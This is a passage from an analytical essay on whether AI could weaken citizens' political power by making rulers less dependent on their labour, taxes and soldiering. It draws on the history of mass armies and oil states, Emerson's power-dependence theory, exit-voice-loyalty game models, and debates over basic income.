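| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the rise of mass armies mainly to railways. An army on foot had to feed itself largely from the land it crossed, so an army of several million men would soon have starved. Trains could bring both the men and their food.

They tested this explanation by looking for changes after three dates. Armies became much larger after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways. They became smaller after 1970, around the time that guided missiles let states destroy distant targets with fewer men. The French Revolution of 1789, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference to army size across the great powers.

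Countries with more kilometres of railway also mobilised more of their people. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments seldom built railways in order to raise large armies, which makes it less likely that the demand for large armies explains the link. They are less confident about missiles, for which they have no such evidence.

Railways also widened the range of people rulers needed. Earlier conscription usually let richer men pay for a replacement or escape service in some other way. Prussia adopted a more general duty to serve in 1813, but Austria did so only in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

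These data cover the size of armies and how states filled them, and the link to political rights comes from other work. Von Knebel reports that Europe passed most of its universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, and he takes one explanation from Ticchi and Vindigni (2008). A ruler who asks men to risk their lives can promise them a share of the country's wealth in return, but he might break his promise once the war is over. Giving them the vote makes the promise more credible because they can use it to defend their share.

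This would explain why soldiers might get the vote and not just higher pay. But wars also bankrupt governments and bring down regimes, so we can't tell from the timing of the laws alone whether the need for soldiers caused them.

The great powers' armies shrank after 1970, yet Andersen and Ross describe a wave of countries becoming democratic in the 1980s and 1990s. This is also evidence against the view that rights disappear along with the need that produced them. States still needed their citizens' work and taxes, which may explain why needing fewer soldiers did so little damage to rights. Rights may also last because people have become used to them and can defend them by voting.

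AI has so far replaced few soldiers, though it has begun to take over some of the work that supports them. Von Knebel cites reporting on the war in Gaza about an AI system that helped to choose bombing targets, a job that intelligence officers would otherwise do. The United States set up the Replicator programme to field thousands of autonomous military systems. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* mentions the programme but adds that even autonomous forces need supplies, maintenance and organisation, which people still largely provide.

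### Police and officials

A ruler needs police and officials partly to get everything else. They collect taxes, break up strikes and find men who ignore their call-up papers. If enough police and officials stop obeying, a ruler can lose control of the country even with plenty of money.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways in which relying on human security forces restrains governments. A ruler cannot treat these forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders.

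Rulers with oil money still need people to enforce their rule. One of Ross's explanations for the link between oil and dictatorship is that oil money pays for more police and soldiers. But those police and soldiers can change sides. An AI system that could do their work would remove that risk, as long as the ruler or his suppliers could control it.

Machines have gone furthest in surveillance. Governments used to need many informants and analysts to keep track of a population, and those people could read only so much. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites a survey by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, which found that at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019, 64 of them with facial recognition.

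A ruler with surveillance software still needs police to make arrests and soldiers to hold the streets. But if the software finds the organisers of a protest early, he may need only a few loyal officers to detain them, where he would once have needed thousands to face the crowd.

Von Knebel finds little sign that guns in citizens' hands would make up for this. Countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, yet rebels needed the help of NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Cheap autonomous drones might one day give rebels more of a chance, but von Knebel notes that they would also arm people with much worse aims.

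Officials have a less obvious kind of power because they decide how strictly to apply rules. A tax inspector can overlook a small debt, and a judge can read a harsh law narrowly. Rulers also rely on officials for information. Von Knebel argues that the Soviet Union suffered because its central planners could not process enough information, and that AI might remove this long-standing weakness of dictatorships.

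By late 2026, replacing officials with AI was still mostly at the planning stage, as in the United Arab Emirates. Software that drafts letters or sorts applications may let a ministry hire fewer clerks while leaving the decisions to people. The ministry would then still need people who could say no, but fewer of them.

### Less needed, or not needed at all

*The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* argue that AI could make rulers in many countries less dependent on their citizens, as oil did in some. Both are mainly about a future in which AI can do most human work.

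Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in that case. An oil state still needs people to run the government and guard the wells, and its rulers know the oil may run out. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia, which has tried to reform its treatment of women while trying to develop other industries. AI does not run out, and it could replace the officials and guards as well as the taxpayers. States would then have no financial reason to pay for schools, and most people might be unable to earn enough to live on.

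*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that obvious remedies may have political drawbacks. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will be able to buy what they need, but they will rely on the state for that income. In Emerson's terms, citizens become more dependent on the ruler as the ruler becomes less dependent on them, and both changes increase the ruler's power advantage.

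Stephen Holmes, a professor of law, makes a similar argument in *The AI curse* (2026), but accepts that AI may help more workers than it replaces and may create jobs nobody has thought of yet. He argues that these benefits would not be enough to protect democracy, because AI "has only to make elites less dependent" on ordinary people.

In Emerson's equations, any fall in a ruler's dependence on citizens reduces the citizens' power, even if they remain useful. A small fall might not matter much in practice, though. A government that could replace a third of its officials still could not function if all of them walked out, but it could replace a few who refused an order much more easily than before.

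Holmes thinks rulers' need for citizens began to decline before AI, as professional soldiers replaced mass armies and automation made many workers insecure. If he is right, AI would speed up a change already under way. But the spread of democracy after 1970 suggests that this need can fall quite far in one respect before political rights suffer.

His essay also gives an example that AI would not obviously affect. Industrial cities built sewers and piped in clean water partly because diseases spread from the poor to the rich. In this case, the rich needed nothing from their poorer neighbours except not to be infected by them. A ruler who no longer needed workers would still have that reason to pay for public health, unless he could live far from everyone else. Holmes also points out that AI creates a new need, because companies usually have to get local permission to build data centres.

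### Rulers who spend on people they do not tax

The Gulf states seem to contradict the argument that rulers look after only the people they need. Their rulers get most of their money from oil, yet many spend heavily on health care and schools for their citizens.

*The Intelligence Curse* illustrates the problem with a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat had ruled each one since then. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

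Oil money does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Oman's record on child health also makes it hard to believe Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat bought support with public services, while elsewhere a small group kept the money. The Gulf states are therefore less of an exception to Emerson's theory than they first appear, because their rulers still depend on citizens not to revolt.

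Drago and Laine reply that rulers still have an incentive to neglect people even if fear keeps them from acting on it, and that rulers who make concessions under threat can return to repression later. They add that advanced AI might let a state spot nearly every threat in advance, and that autonomous weapons might defeat any uprising it missed.

Their last reply is the strongest, but it depends on what AI might do in the future. The first two apply to any concession a ruler makes under pressure, including many that have lasted for generations. Von Knebel draws almost the opposite lesson from the Gulf, that autocracies which provide basic services might be the most stable kind because they would also have popular support.

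Citizens whose ruler no longer needs them could be comfortable and still have very little power. Gulf rulers have given their people clinics and schools without giving them much say in government. Holmes describes rights that nobody needs to respect as favours, which the giver can take back. Rising incomes in an automated economy would therefore not prove that citizens had kept their power over the ruler.

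Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it has used the money for the public. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strong democracies did not. Ross also saw little sign of harm in rich countries, and Andersen and Ross say other studies find no average effect of oil income on existing democracies.

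This should somewhat reassure people in established democracies. But Norway's government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it has always needed Norwegians to do the country's work and staff its police. Oil replaced only part of one contribution that citizens make, their taxes. No one has yet observed a democracy whose government could do without several of these contributions at once.

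### How quickly it could happen

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly. They argue that the effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change how they work to use new abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Much of what officials do is open-ended, such as deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

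The history of armies and oil supports the view that new resources are slow to change what rulers need from their people. Britain had passenger trains from 1830 but did not introduce conscription until 1916. Several countries were producing oil in quantity by the 1940s, but governments took control of most of the profits only in the 1970s. Both changes also required a political decision.

AI could spread faster than railways did because governments can copy software more quickly than they could lay track. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that competition between states will put those that hold back at a disadvantage. Even so, a tax office cannot dismiss its inspectors as soon as a model passes a test. It must first connect the model to its records, and a court may have to decide whether a machine's assessment is lawful. Until then, the office still needs its inspectors, who can refuse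 to work.

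## The change in the balance, worked through in numbers

A ruler who can get revenue and work from AI has less reason to listen to the people who used to supply them. Emerson did not give an exact formula for dependence, so calculating how much less requires an assumption he did not make. The figures below therefore only illustrate his theory and do not describe any real state.

Assume that a party's dependence is its motivational investment multiplied by the share of what it wants that it could not get elsewhere:

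dependence = investment × (1 − outside share)

The outside share counts only what a party could get elsewhere without giving up more than it can bear, whether or not it has already done so. If a ruler could hand 80% of his officials' work to software tomorrow, his outside share for that work is 80% even while every official still has a job.

### From 8 and 8 to 8 and 2

Suppose the ruler and the citizens each have an investment of 10, and each could get 20% of what they want elsewhere. Each side's dependence on the other is then 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the relation is balanced.

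If AI raises the ruler's outside share from 20% to 80%, his dependence on citizens falls to 10 × 0.2 = 2, while theirs on him stays at 8. His power advantage is then 6, and mutual dependence drops from 8 to 5. No state is close to an 80% outside share; the figure represents the kind of future that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

The ruler's power over citizens is still 8, just as child A's power over B did not grow. But the citizens' power over him has fallen from 8 to 2. They could once have got something he would resist at a strength of 5, but now they can't.

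Each of Emerson's four operations can close the gap:

| Operation | What changes | Citizens' dependence | Ruler's dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8 | 2 |
| Withdrawal | Citizens' investment falls from 10 to 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Network extension | Citizens' outside share rises from 20% to 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Status-giving | Ruler's investment rises from 10 to 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Denial of the substitute | Ruler's outside share falls back to 20% | 8 | 8 |

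A coalition among citizens isn't enough to produce the last row, because the ruler can still turn to AI. His dependence returns to 8 only if somebody keeps the AI from him.

Status-giving looks implausible in the table, since few rulers would come to want the same taxes and labour four times as much. A ruler could more plausibly come to want something new. If he wanted recognition at a strength of 6 and could get it only from citizens, his dependence would be 2 + 6 = 8, assuming his needs for different things can be added together.

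Citizens can also combine smaller changes. If their investment fell to 5 and their outside share rose to 50%, their dependence would be 2.5, which is almost low enough for balance.

### Independence and influence

The power advantage is zero whether the ruler and citizens depend on each other at a level of 2 or 8, but citizens would live very differently in the two cases.

At 2, citizens have become independent of the ruler. He can make them do little that they don't want to do, and they can make him do just as little. A town with its own wells, clinic and school could ignore a threat to cut its services, but it could not get the ruler to repair the national railway or stop a war. At 8, citizens still have a lot of influence over him, though he can also demand a great deal from them.

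Withdrawal and network extension restore balance at a lower level of mutual dependence than status-giving and denial do. The first two reduce the citizens' dependence and leave the ruler's as low as AI made it, while the other two raise the ruler's dependence. This holds for any formula in which, as Emerson proposed, dependence rises with how much a party values what the other controls and falls with how easily that party can get it elsewhere.

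### A ruler who can replace everything

When the ruler's outside share is 80%, his investment must rise to 40 to bring his dependence back to 8. At 90% it must rise to 80, at 95% to 160 and at 99% to 800. At 100% his investment is multiplied by zero, so he could become far greedier for revenue and still not need his taxpayers at all.

Citizens could still try to need the ruler less, through withdrawal or network extension. But these could balance the relationship only at zero, where neither side could get anything from the other.

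Citizens have power over such a ruler only if they deny him part of the substitute or provide something that AI cannot. If they reduced the share he could get elsewhere from 100% to 90%, they would have a power of 1. A ruler might also want calm streets, with a strength of 5. If only citizens' restraint could keep the streets calm, his dependence on them would be 5. If automated policing could provide 90% of that calm, his dependence would be 0.5.

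The result at 100% depends on the formula. If dependence were investment divided by availability, as Emerson's wording suggests, it would shrink as the substitute became more plentiful but never reach zero, so a large enough rise in investment could always restore balance. In practice this would help citizens little if the ruler had to want their work hundreds of times more than before.

### A game of exit, voice and loyalty

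Emerson's equations treat a ruler's dependence on citizens as power for the citizens. A game in which each side chooses its moves can test whether this is right. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) builds such a game from the ideas in the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

The players are a government and a citizen, who can also stand for a group. The government has already taken something worth 1 from her, for example by raising a tax or removing a right. She has three possible responses:

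- Exit means that she accepts the loss but changes her behaviour. She might emigrate, move her savings, work less or vote for another party.
- Voice means that she tries to get the benefit back, for example by protesting or lobbying. This costs her c.
- Loyalty means that she accepts the loss and carries on as before. She need not feel any attachment to the government.

If she uses voice, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between exit and loyalty. Exit is worth E to her, and keeping her loyal is worth L to the government.

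| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She exits at once | E | 1 |
| She stays loyal at once | 0 | 1 + L |
| She uses voice and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She uses voice, the government ignores her and she exits | E − c | 1 |
| She uses voice, the government ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve the game by starting from the last choice. An ignored citizen will leave only if E is above zero, so only then is her exit credible. If E is zero or less, the government can safely ignore her, because it keeps both the benefit and the citizen. Otherwise, it has to choose between the citizen, worth L, and the benefit it took, worth 1, and it gives way only if L is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent if L is greater than 1 and autonomous if it is not.

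This leads to four equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player could do better by choosing differently:

- If E is zero or less, the citizen stays loyal and gets nothing back, whatever L is.
- If E is above zero and L is 1 or less, she exits at once.
- If E is above zero but no more than 1 − c, and L is above 1, she uses voice and the government gives way.
- If E is more than 1 − c and L is above 1, she exits at once. The government would have given way, but leaving is worth more to her than winning.

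### The same citizen before and after AI

Suppose E is 0.2, c is 0.1 and L is 1.5. If the government ignored the citizen's protest, she would leave, since leaving would give her 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and staying would give her −0.1. The government would then have 1. It would have 1.5 if it gave way, so it gives way. Knowing this, she protests and ends up with 0.9.

Now suppose AI can do most of what she did, and L falls to 0.6. The government would rather keep the 1 that it took than have her loyalty. Protesting first and then exiting would leave her with 0.1, so she exits at once and gets 0.2. Her alternatives are the same as before, and protesting would take the same amount off her payoff, but she has lost most of what she could have won.

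Raising E to 0.8 makes her much better off, because she now leaves with 0.8. But the government still keeps 1 and returns nothing. Better alternatives have made her more independent of the government without giving her any influence over it, as network extension did in the numerical example.

The game also exposes a gap in Emerson's equation. If leaving would make her worse off, so that E is −0.2, the government that values her loyalty at 1.5 still depends on her but ignores her because she will stay. It gets 2.5, its highest possible payoff. So banning a substitute could bring a ruler's dependence on citizens back to 8 and still leave them without influence, unless they had a credible exit. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, whose government looked secure until an open border gave citizens a way out in 1989.

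The outcome changes when L passes 1 because the government has taken something worth exactly 1. If it had taken something worth only 0.5, a government with L at 0.6 would give it back. L is therefore roughly the value of the largest thing the citizen can make the government return, which is close to Emerson's definition of power. As L falls, citizens would lose the big disputes first and keep winning small ones for a while.

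L also differs from one citizen to another. Clark and colleagues cite research on Mexico between 1876 and 1929, when governments preyed on the general population but looked after industries that used advanced technology, whose skilled people could credibly threaten to leave. A ruler with AI might likewise take care to keep a few engineers while ignoring everybody else.

Clark and colleagues argue that the share of a government's revenue that comes from oil matters, not the absolute amount. By the same reasoning, a government that collected large sums from AI companies could still need its taxpayers almost as much as before, provided the taxpayers' payments grew about as fast as the companies' did.

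### Why silence is hard to read

In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If L is 1.5 and the citizen has a credible exit, the government doesn't take it, because she could force the government to give it back and her protest would also do the government some harm. If L is 0.6, the government takes the benefit, because 1 is more than 0.6.

The government therefore dares not provoke its most powerful citizens, so they never have to protest. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family who reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and kept out of public view. People with no credible exit don't protest either, because it would be useless. This means the absence of protest cannot show whether a ruler still needs his people.

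Citizens may also be unsure whether L is still 1.5 or has fallen to 0.6. For the citizen with E at 0.2, protest yields 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, while leaving at once yields 0.2. Protest is worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a one in eight chance that the government still needs her. With E at 0.8, the chance has to be at least one in two. A better exit makes her safer but also more likely to leave without finding out whether she could have won.

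### Having no way out

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa objects that Clark and colleagues' game assumes a group can already act together and leaves out how it came to do so. He argues that people often begin to act together because they cannot escape.

Schoppa borrows an example from Luis Medina, who studies collective action, in which a dictator considers raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water, so the increase would harm everyone at once, and each person would have reason to expect others to join a protest. Petrol is almost as hard to avoid, and he cites a count of at least 19 countries where attempts to raise its price, from 2006 onwards, were followed by protests. People who seldom leave their neighbourhoods or workplaces also get to know each other, which helps them organise.

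Such protests can work before they threaten to remove anyone from power. A ruler who doesn't know how much people will bear might double the price of water, then triple it, and stop when he sees the first signs of organisation. In the game, the government already knows everything about the citizen, so it learns nothing from her protest.

Schoppa concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. They respond worst in between, where leaving is too difficult to be a serious threat but easy enough to discourage people from organising. Partial network extension could therefore make a government less responsive. If citizens' outside share rose from 20% to 50%, their dependence would fall from 8 to 5. The ruler would still have an advantage of 3, and some of the people who might have led a campaign for better schools would have moved their children to private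 ones.

There is little evidence on this mechanism. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021) describes a survey experiment in which people in the UK imagined that their doctor's practice had got worse and that they had zero, one or four other practices to choose from. The number of alternatives did not affect whether they would complain. This counts against the idea that a lack of alternatives alone makes people speak up, but an imagined decline at a doctor's practice is very different from a fivefold rise in the price of water.

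### Which part of the result changes

If Schoppa is right, the weak point is the game's condition on E. Citizens with nowhere to go might still organise, and their threat to refuse could be credible if they all refused together, even though one person's threat would not be.

Schoppa's objection weakens the condition on L much less. He accepts that, under the game's assumptions, an organised group must still threaten to withhold its loyalty, for example by rebelling or by voting the government out. That threat works only if the ruler would lose something he values.

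Some of Schoppa's other evidence also depends on rulers needing people. He cites Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), who found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils when it was hard to judge how much tax the land could bear. Those rulers wanted to hear about hardship because they hoped to tax the same farmers again. A ruler whose revenue came from AI would have less use for that information.

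Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, offers a way to put the two sides together. In his model, a ruler and citizens divide something worth 1. Citizens who have not organised get only as much as they would have if they left. If they pay the cost of organising, they bargain with the ruler and get:

(1 + what citizens would have if they left − what the ruler would have if they left) ÷ 2

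Suppose the ruler would have 0.2 if the citizens left. If the citizens would also have 0.2, organising raises what they get from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If they would have nothing, organising raises it from 0 to 0.4. Having no way out gives citizens more reason to organise, as Schoppa argues.

Now suppose AI raises what the ruler would have without the citizens to 0.8. Citizens with no way out would get only 0.1 by organising. If organising cost them 0.25, they would have organised before this change but would not now. Gehlbach gives a real case of this kind from 1990s Russia, where workers often put up quietly with long wage delays. The delays were concentrated at firms that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving. On Schoppa's account, having few other places to go should have encouraged these workers to organise.

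Gehlbach's model also qualifies one conclusion from the earlier game. As long as the ruler and citizens together are better off when citizens stay, even a ruler facing unorganised citizens has to match what they could get by leaving. Better alternatives can therefore win them better treatment from a ruler who still gains a little by keeping them, until he would rather let them go than match those alternatives.

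### Revolt against a ruler who does not need workers

Citizens who cannot leave and whose work has lost its value could still revolt. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr model this case in *Automation and Repression* (2026). In their model, owners of capital control the state, and workers revolt if enough of them expect others to join. Automation moves income from workers to owners, which makes a successful revolt more likely.

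To reduce that risk, the state can limit automation, share its income or pay for repression. As automation advances, sharing becomes more expensive because it takes more to keep workers from revolting, while repression still costs a fixed share of output. Repression therefore becomes more attractive, and the state eventually chooses it unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very costly. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners become increasingly willing to back a coup.

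In Emerson's terms, the ruler still wants peace from citizens, and repression is his substitute for it. Schoppa may be right that desperate people will organise, but in this model a stronger threat of revolt makes the state more likely to repress them. Eibl and Hertog argue that the opposite happened in Oman, where the threat of revolt led the ruler to spend on public services.

The difference may depend on the cost of repression. Acemoglu and colleagues justify a large fixed cost by noting that a state needs an army and security forces that are trained and willing to put down protests. If that cost is high enough, the state in their model keeps sharing its income no matter how far automation advances.

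## Withdrawal: wanting less of what the ruler provides

Citizens who cannot make a ruler share what he has may still come to want it less. Emerson calls this withdrawal, a fall in the weaker party's motivational investment. The other three operations require someone else, such as a rival provider, a ruler who cares for praise, or fellow citizens who will act together. A person can withdraw alone, which may be why Emerson expects withdrawal when circumstances block the other operations.

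Emerson illustrates the result with invented figures for a group of five. The least valued member's dependence on the group is 5, and the group's dependence on that member is 1. Withdrawal lowers the member's dependence to 1. The member is then no longer at a disadvantage but has hardly any tie to the group.

Emerson expects a group to settle into withdrawal only if few people join or leave it, because newcomers still hope to rise. A country gets newcomers with every generation, so the children of people who gave up on a government career may still apply for one.

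### Why a strike is not withdrawal

Withdrawal in Emerson's sense means wanting less of what the other party provides, so it doesn't include going on strike or refusing to pay taxes. Strikers withdraw their labour, but they want their wages as much as ever, and usually want higher ones. They withhold work the employer needs, and they win if he can't get anyone else to do it. Emerson therefore treats organised labour as coalition formation, and reads Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call to form a coalition.

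Both things can happen at once. A man who decides that he can live on half his wages may halve his hours, and the ruler then collects less tax from him. He is also harder to pressure because he needs less money, and that would be true even if a machine took over the hours he gave up. AI that could do strikers' work would break their strike, but it would not make people want wages they had decided they could live without.

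### Lowered hopes

Emerson counts the lowered hopes of oppressed groups as withdrawal. By his definition, people who have stopped hoping for schools and fair courts have made their relation with the ruler more equal, though few would say they were better off.

Some people who don't use what the ruler provides may not have withdrawn. A farmer who never goes to court may think going is useless. If he would eagerly accept a fair hearing, he still wants one, and the ruler can still gain his obedience by offering one.

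Others may have undergone cost reduction instead, which leaves them as dependent as before. In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window because the authorities expect it and he wants a quiet life. If he has stopped minding the slogan, he has reduced the cost of obeying. But he still wants what the authorities can take away, so they could probably get him to do something worse.

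Havel then imagines that the greengrocer takes the sign down. He loses his post as manager, part of his pay and his hopes of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may lose their chance of higher education. A greengrocer who no longer cared about the post or the holiday would find this easier to bear, but he would probably still care about his children's education.

### Which wants can shrink

Promotion, honours and comforts are the easiest things to give up. People can also want less income, but they still need enough to live on.

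Where that limit lies depends partly on property. Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, describes a traveller who finds a casino surrounded by open land and leaves because he dislikes the games. Twenty years later the casino owns all of Nevada, and he can't eat or sleep there without working for one of its owners. Widerquist calls people propertyless if they cannot meet their basic needs without serving somebody who controls resources. A subsistence farmer is not propertyless in this sense, however hard he works, but a tenant farmer is. The farmer with land can cut his wants to what the land yields, while somebody without land or savings soon can't want less without going hungry.

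People can do without some public services, but not without water or medical care. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that gave households in drought-prone parts of Brazil their own water cisterns. These households asked politicians for fewer private favours, and J-PAL's *Harvesting Rainfall* adds that mayors seeking re-election did worse. The families wanted water as much as before but had another source of it, so this was network extension rather than withdrawal.

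The ruler creates much of people's need for legal standing. Few people would care about an identity card if they could rent a flat or open a bank account without one, so a government can increase that need by requiring the card for more things. People can hardly reduce their need for safety, as noted in the discussion of force, so a ruler who can threaten it keeps a hold over people who have given up nearly everything else.

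### Keeping out of reach in the hills

In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott (2009) describes withdrawal on a very large scale in Zomia, an upland region of 2.5 million square kilometres that stretches from Vietnam to north-eastern India. About 100 million people from minority groups live there. Scott argues that many of the hill peoples descended from people who had fled the valley states to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and wars, although those states regarded them as primitives who had never learned to live under a government.

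In his account, they then kept the state away by scattering over rough country, moving often, and changing their ethnic identity when it suited them. *Zomia* (2010), a short discussion of the book, explains how this frustrated officials, who could hardly administer people who spoke so many languages and kept moving their fields.

These habits also meant that hill peoples needed little from a valley king, but distance, not their modest wants, protected them from his slave raiders. Scott calls his thesis controversial and says it makes little sense after 1945, when states began to reach the hills with all-weather roads, aircraft and, more recently, information technology. Governments also moved lowland settlers uphill, partly to get at natural resources. AI surveillance would presumably make hiding harder still.

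### Parallel institutions

People who could not move beyond the state's reach have tried to need it less. In his 1978 essay *The Parallel Polis*, Václav Benda, a Czech mathematician and Catholic dissident, proposed that citizens build their own institutions beside the official ones. Dissidents held seminars in private flats and passed round books they had typed themselves.

This combined two of Emerson's operations. The people in those flats wanted education as much as any student and got it from another source, which is network extension. Giving up the official career and the degree certificate was withdrawal. Teachers who no longer hoped for a university post also had less reason to obey.

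Havel supported Benda's idea but warned against using the parallel community to hide from everybody else's problems. It wasn't a safe place to hide, either. In 1979 a court sent both men to prison for their work on a committee that defended unjustly prosecuted people.

The regime fell ten years later, after mass demonstrations and a general strike, and after the Soviet Union had made it clear that it would not send troops. Dissident circles supplied many of the new leaders, including Havel, who became president. Withdrawal had helped to keep a small opposition alive, but the pressure on the government came from people refusing together to cooperate.

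### Lying flat

Young people in China call this kind of behaviour *tang ping*, or "lying flat". In April 2021 Luo Huazhong, who had left a factory job and was living cheaply on odd jobs, wrote a post defending his way of life. Others took up the phrase to mean giving up on promotion, home ownership or marriage. Censors removed some of the discussion, and that October Xi Jinping wrote in the Communist Party's main journal that China should avoid lying flat.

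Some of these people have withdrawn in Emerson's sense. They don't want advancement, so an employer or official who can provide it has less to offer them. Others may have failed to find what they wanted, and a graduate who would still take a good job depends on whoever can give him one. Official unemployment among city-dwellers aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3% in June 2023.

The party's objection suggests that it still needed young people to work hard. Lying flat therefore gave them a little influence, though only as a side effect, and that influence would disappear if machines could do the work.

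### Living on state payments

AI could make withdrawal harder by increasing what people need from the state. Suppose a worker wants income at a strength of 10 and can get 90% of it without the state's help. By the formula used earlier, his dependence on the state for income is 1. If AI took over most work and he could get only 10% elsewhere, his dependence would rise to 9. Even if he learned to live on half as much, lowering the strength to 5, his dependence would still be 4.5.

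No country is in this position. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. Even so, the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said that a basic income, a regular payment to everybody with no conditions, deserves serious thought. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

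Holmes expects a society that lives on such payments to be "richer in goods but poorer in standing". Unlike wage earners, people on a stipend cannot bargain, because they have nothing to withhold that the payer needs.

### The power to say no

Widerquist reaches almost the opposite conclusion. For him, a free person has the power to refuse to serve others, and somebody who must take a job to eat lacks that power. A choice of employers doesn't help much if all the jobs are bad. In *Basic Income as Power to the People*, he argues that an income large enough to live on would give each person this power separately. A cleaner could turn down a dangerous job without waiting for a union, and a woman could leave a violent husband. He calls it a check on government as well as on employers.

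In Widerquist's sequel to the casino story, reformers take over and run everything democratically, then tell people that the jobs are now fair and that they have a duty to take one. He thinks the majority may be wrong about that, so people should be free to refuse the majority too.

Emerson's equations support this argument as it applies to employers. An unconditional income gives people an alternative to wages, so they depend less on their employers. But they depend more on whoever pays the income.

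In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) objects that whoever pays a basic income can "cut off the spigot" if keeping everyone alive becomes too expensive. She argues that paid work makes people more secure because others depend on them.

Widerquist gives an example of how a payer might use this power. When the Nixon administration was considering a guaranteed income, a spokesperson for American manufacturers testified that union members should lose it as soon as a labour dispute began, which is when they would have needed it to say no to their employer.

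### Making the payment hard to stop

The reply to Bryson is that much depends on how the state pays. If officials decide who deserves help, they can punish one troublesome person without anyone else noticing. A summary of the arguments published at Stanford cites the philosopher Philip Pettit (2007) for the view that an unconditional income frees people from this kind of bureaucratic domination. Stopping a universal payment would hurt everybody on the same day, and by Schoppa's reasoning about the price of water, people are most likely to organise when that happens.

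A law could also tie the payment to national output, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests, so that it rose without a new decision each year. But a ruler who controlled the legislature could repeal that law.

Giving people something to keep might protect them better. In 2008 Uganda's government chose at random which of 535 groups of young people would receive money to start a trade. The one-time grants averaged $382 per person, about a year's income. Four years later, recipients were earning 38% more than the other applicants. In *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017) expected that recipients might reward the government, but recipients were 4 percentage points less likely to say they had voted for the president, whom 88% of the other applicants supported. The share who joined or worked for the opposition rose from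 about 4% to 7%.

Recipients did not report liking the ruling party any less. Blattman and colleagues suggest that recipients with money of their own no longer relied on the party's favours and could act on views they already held. They urge caution because they had not planned to study politics when they designed the trial. They also cite a study in Uruguay, where families on a cash transfer programme became 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to support the government. Gratitude may explain that increase, and the two countries differ in many ways. But Emerson's theory would predict this contrast if people depend more on a payer who can still stop paying.

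A tailor's tools would be worth little if AI did the tailoring. The equivalent of the Ugandan grant might then be a share in the companies or funds that own the machines. Knight reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now prefers this kind of ownership to cash payments alone.

### Who would grant it

Winning an income on these terms is a separate problem. Gourevitch and Stanczyk (2018) argue in *The Basic Income Illusion* that a basic income law cannot replace the work of organising labour. On their account, campaigners assume the existence of a movement strong enough to win the payment. *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018), which partly disagrees with them, compares the mistake they describe to the old joke about an economist on a desert island who assumes he has a can opener.

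In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal* (2025), Widerquist answers that if the rich can see that a basic income threatens them, they can see that strong unions do too, so there is no reason to leave basic income until last. He also puts the net cost of a poverty-line basic income at about 3% of American GDP, rather than the 10% to 13% that Gourevitch and Stanczyk estimate.

Widerquist is right that the same opponents would resist both. But AI makes the order matter more than either side acknowledges, because unions have leverage only while employers need workers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI while those governments still have a reason to care what citizens think. The same argument applies to an unconditional income, since citizens who wait until they need it might have nothing left to bargain with.

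### When a ruler can forbid it

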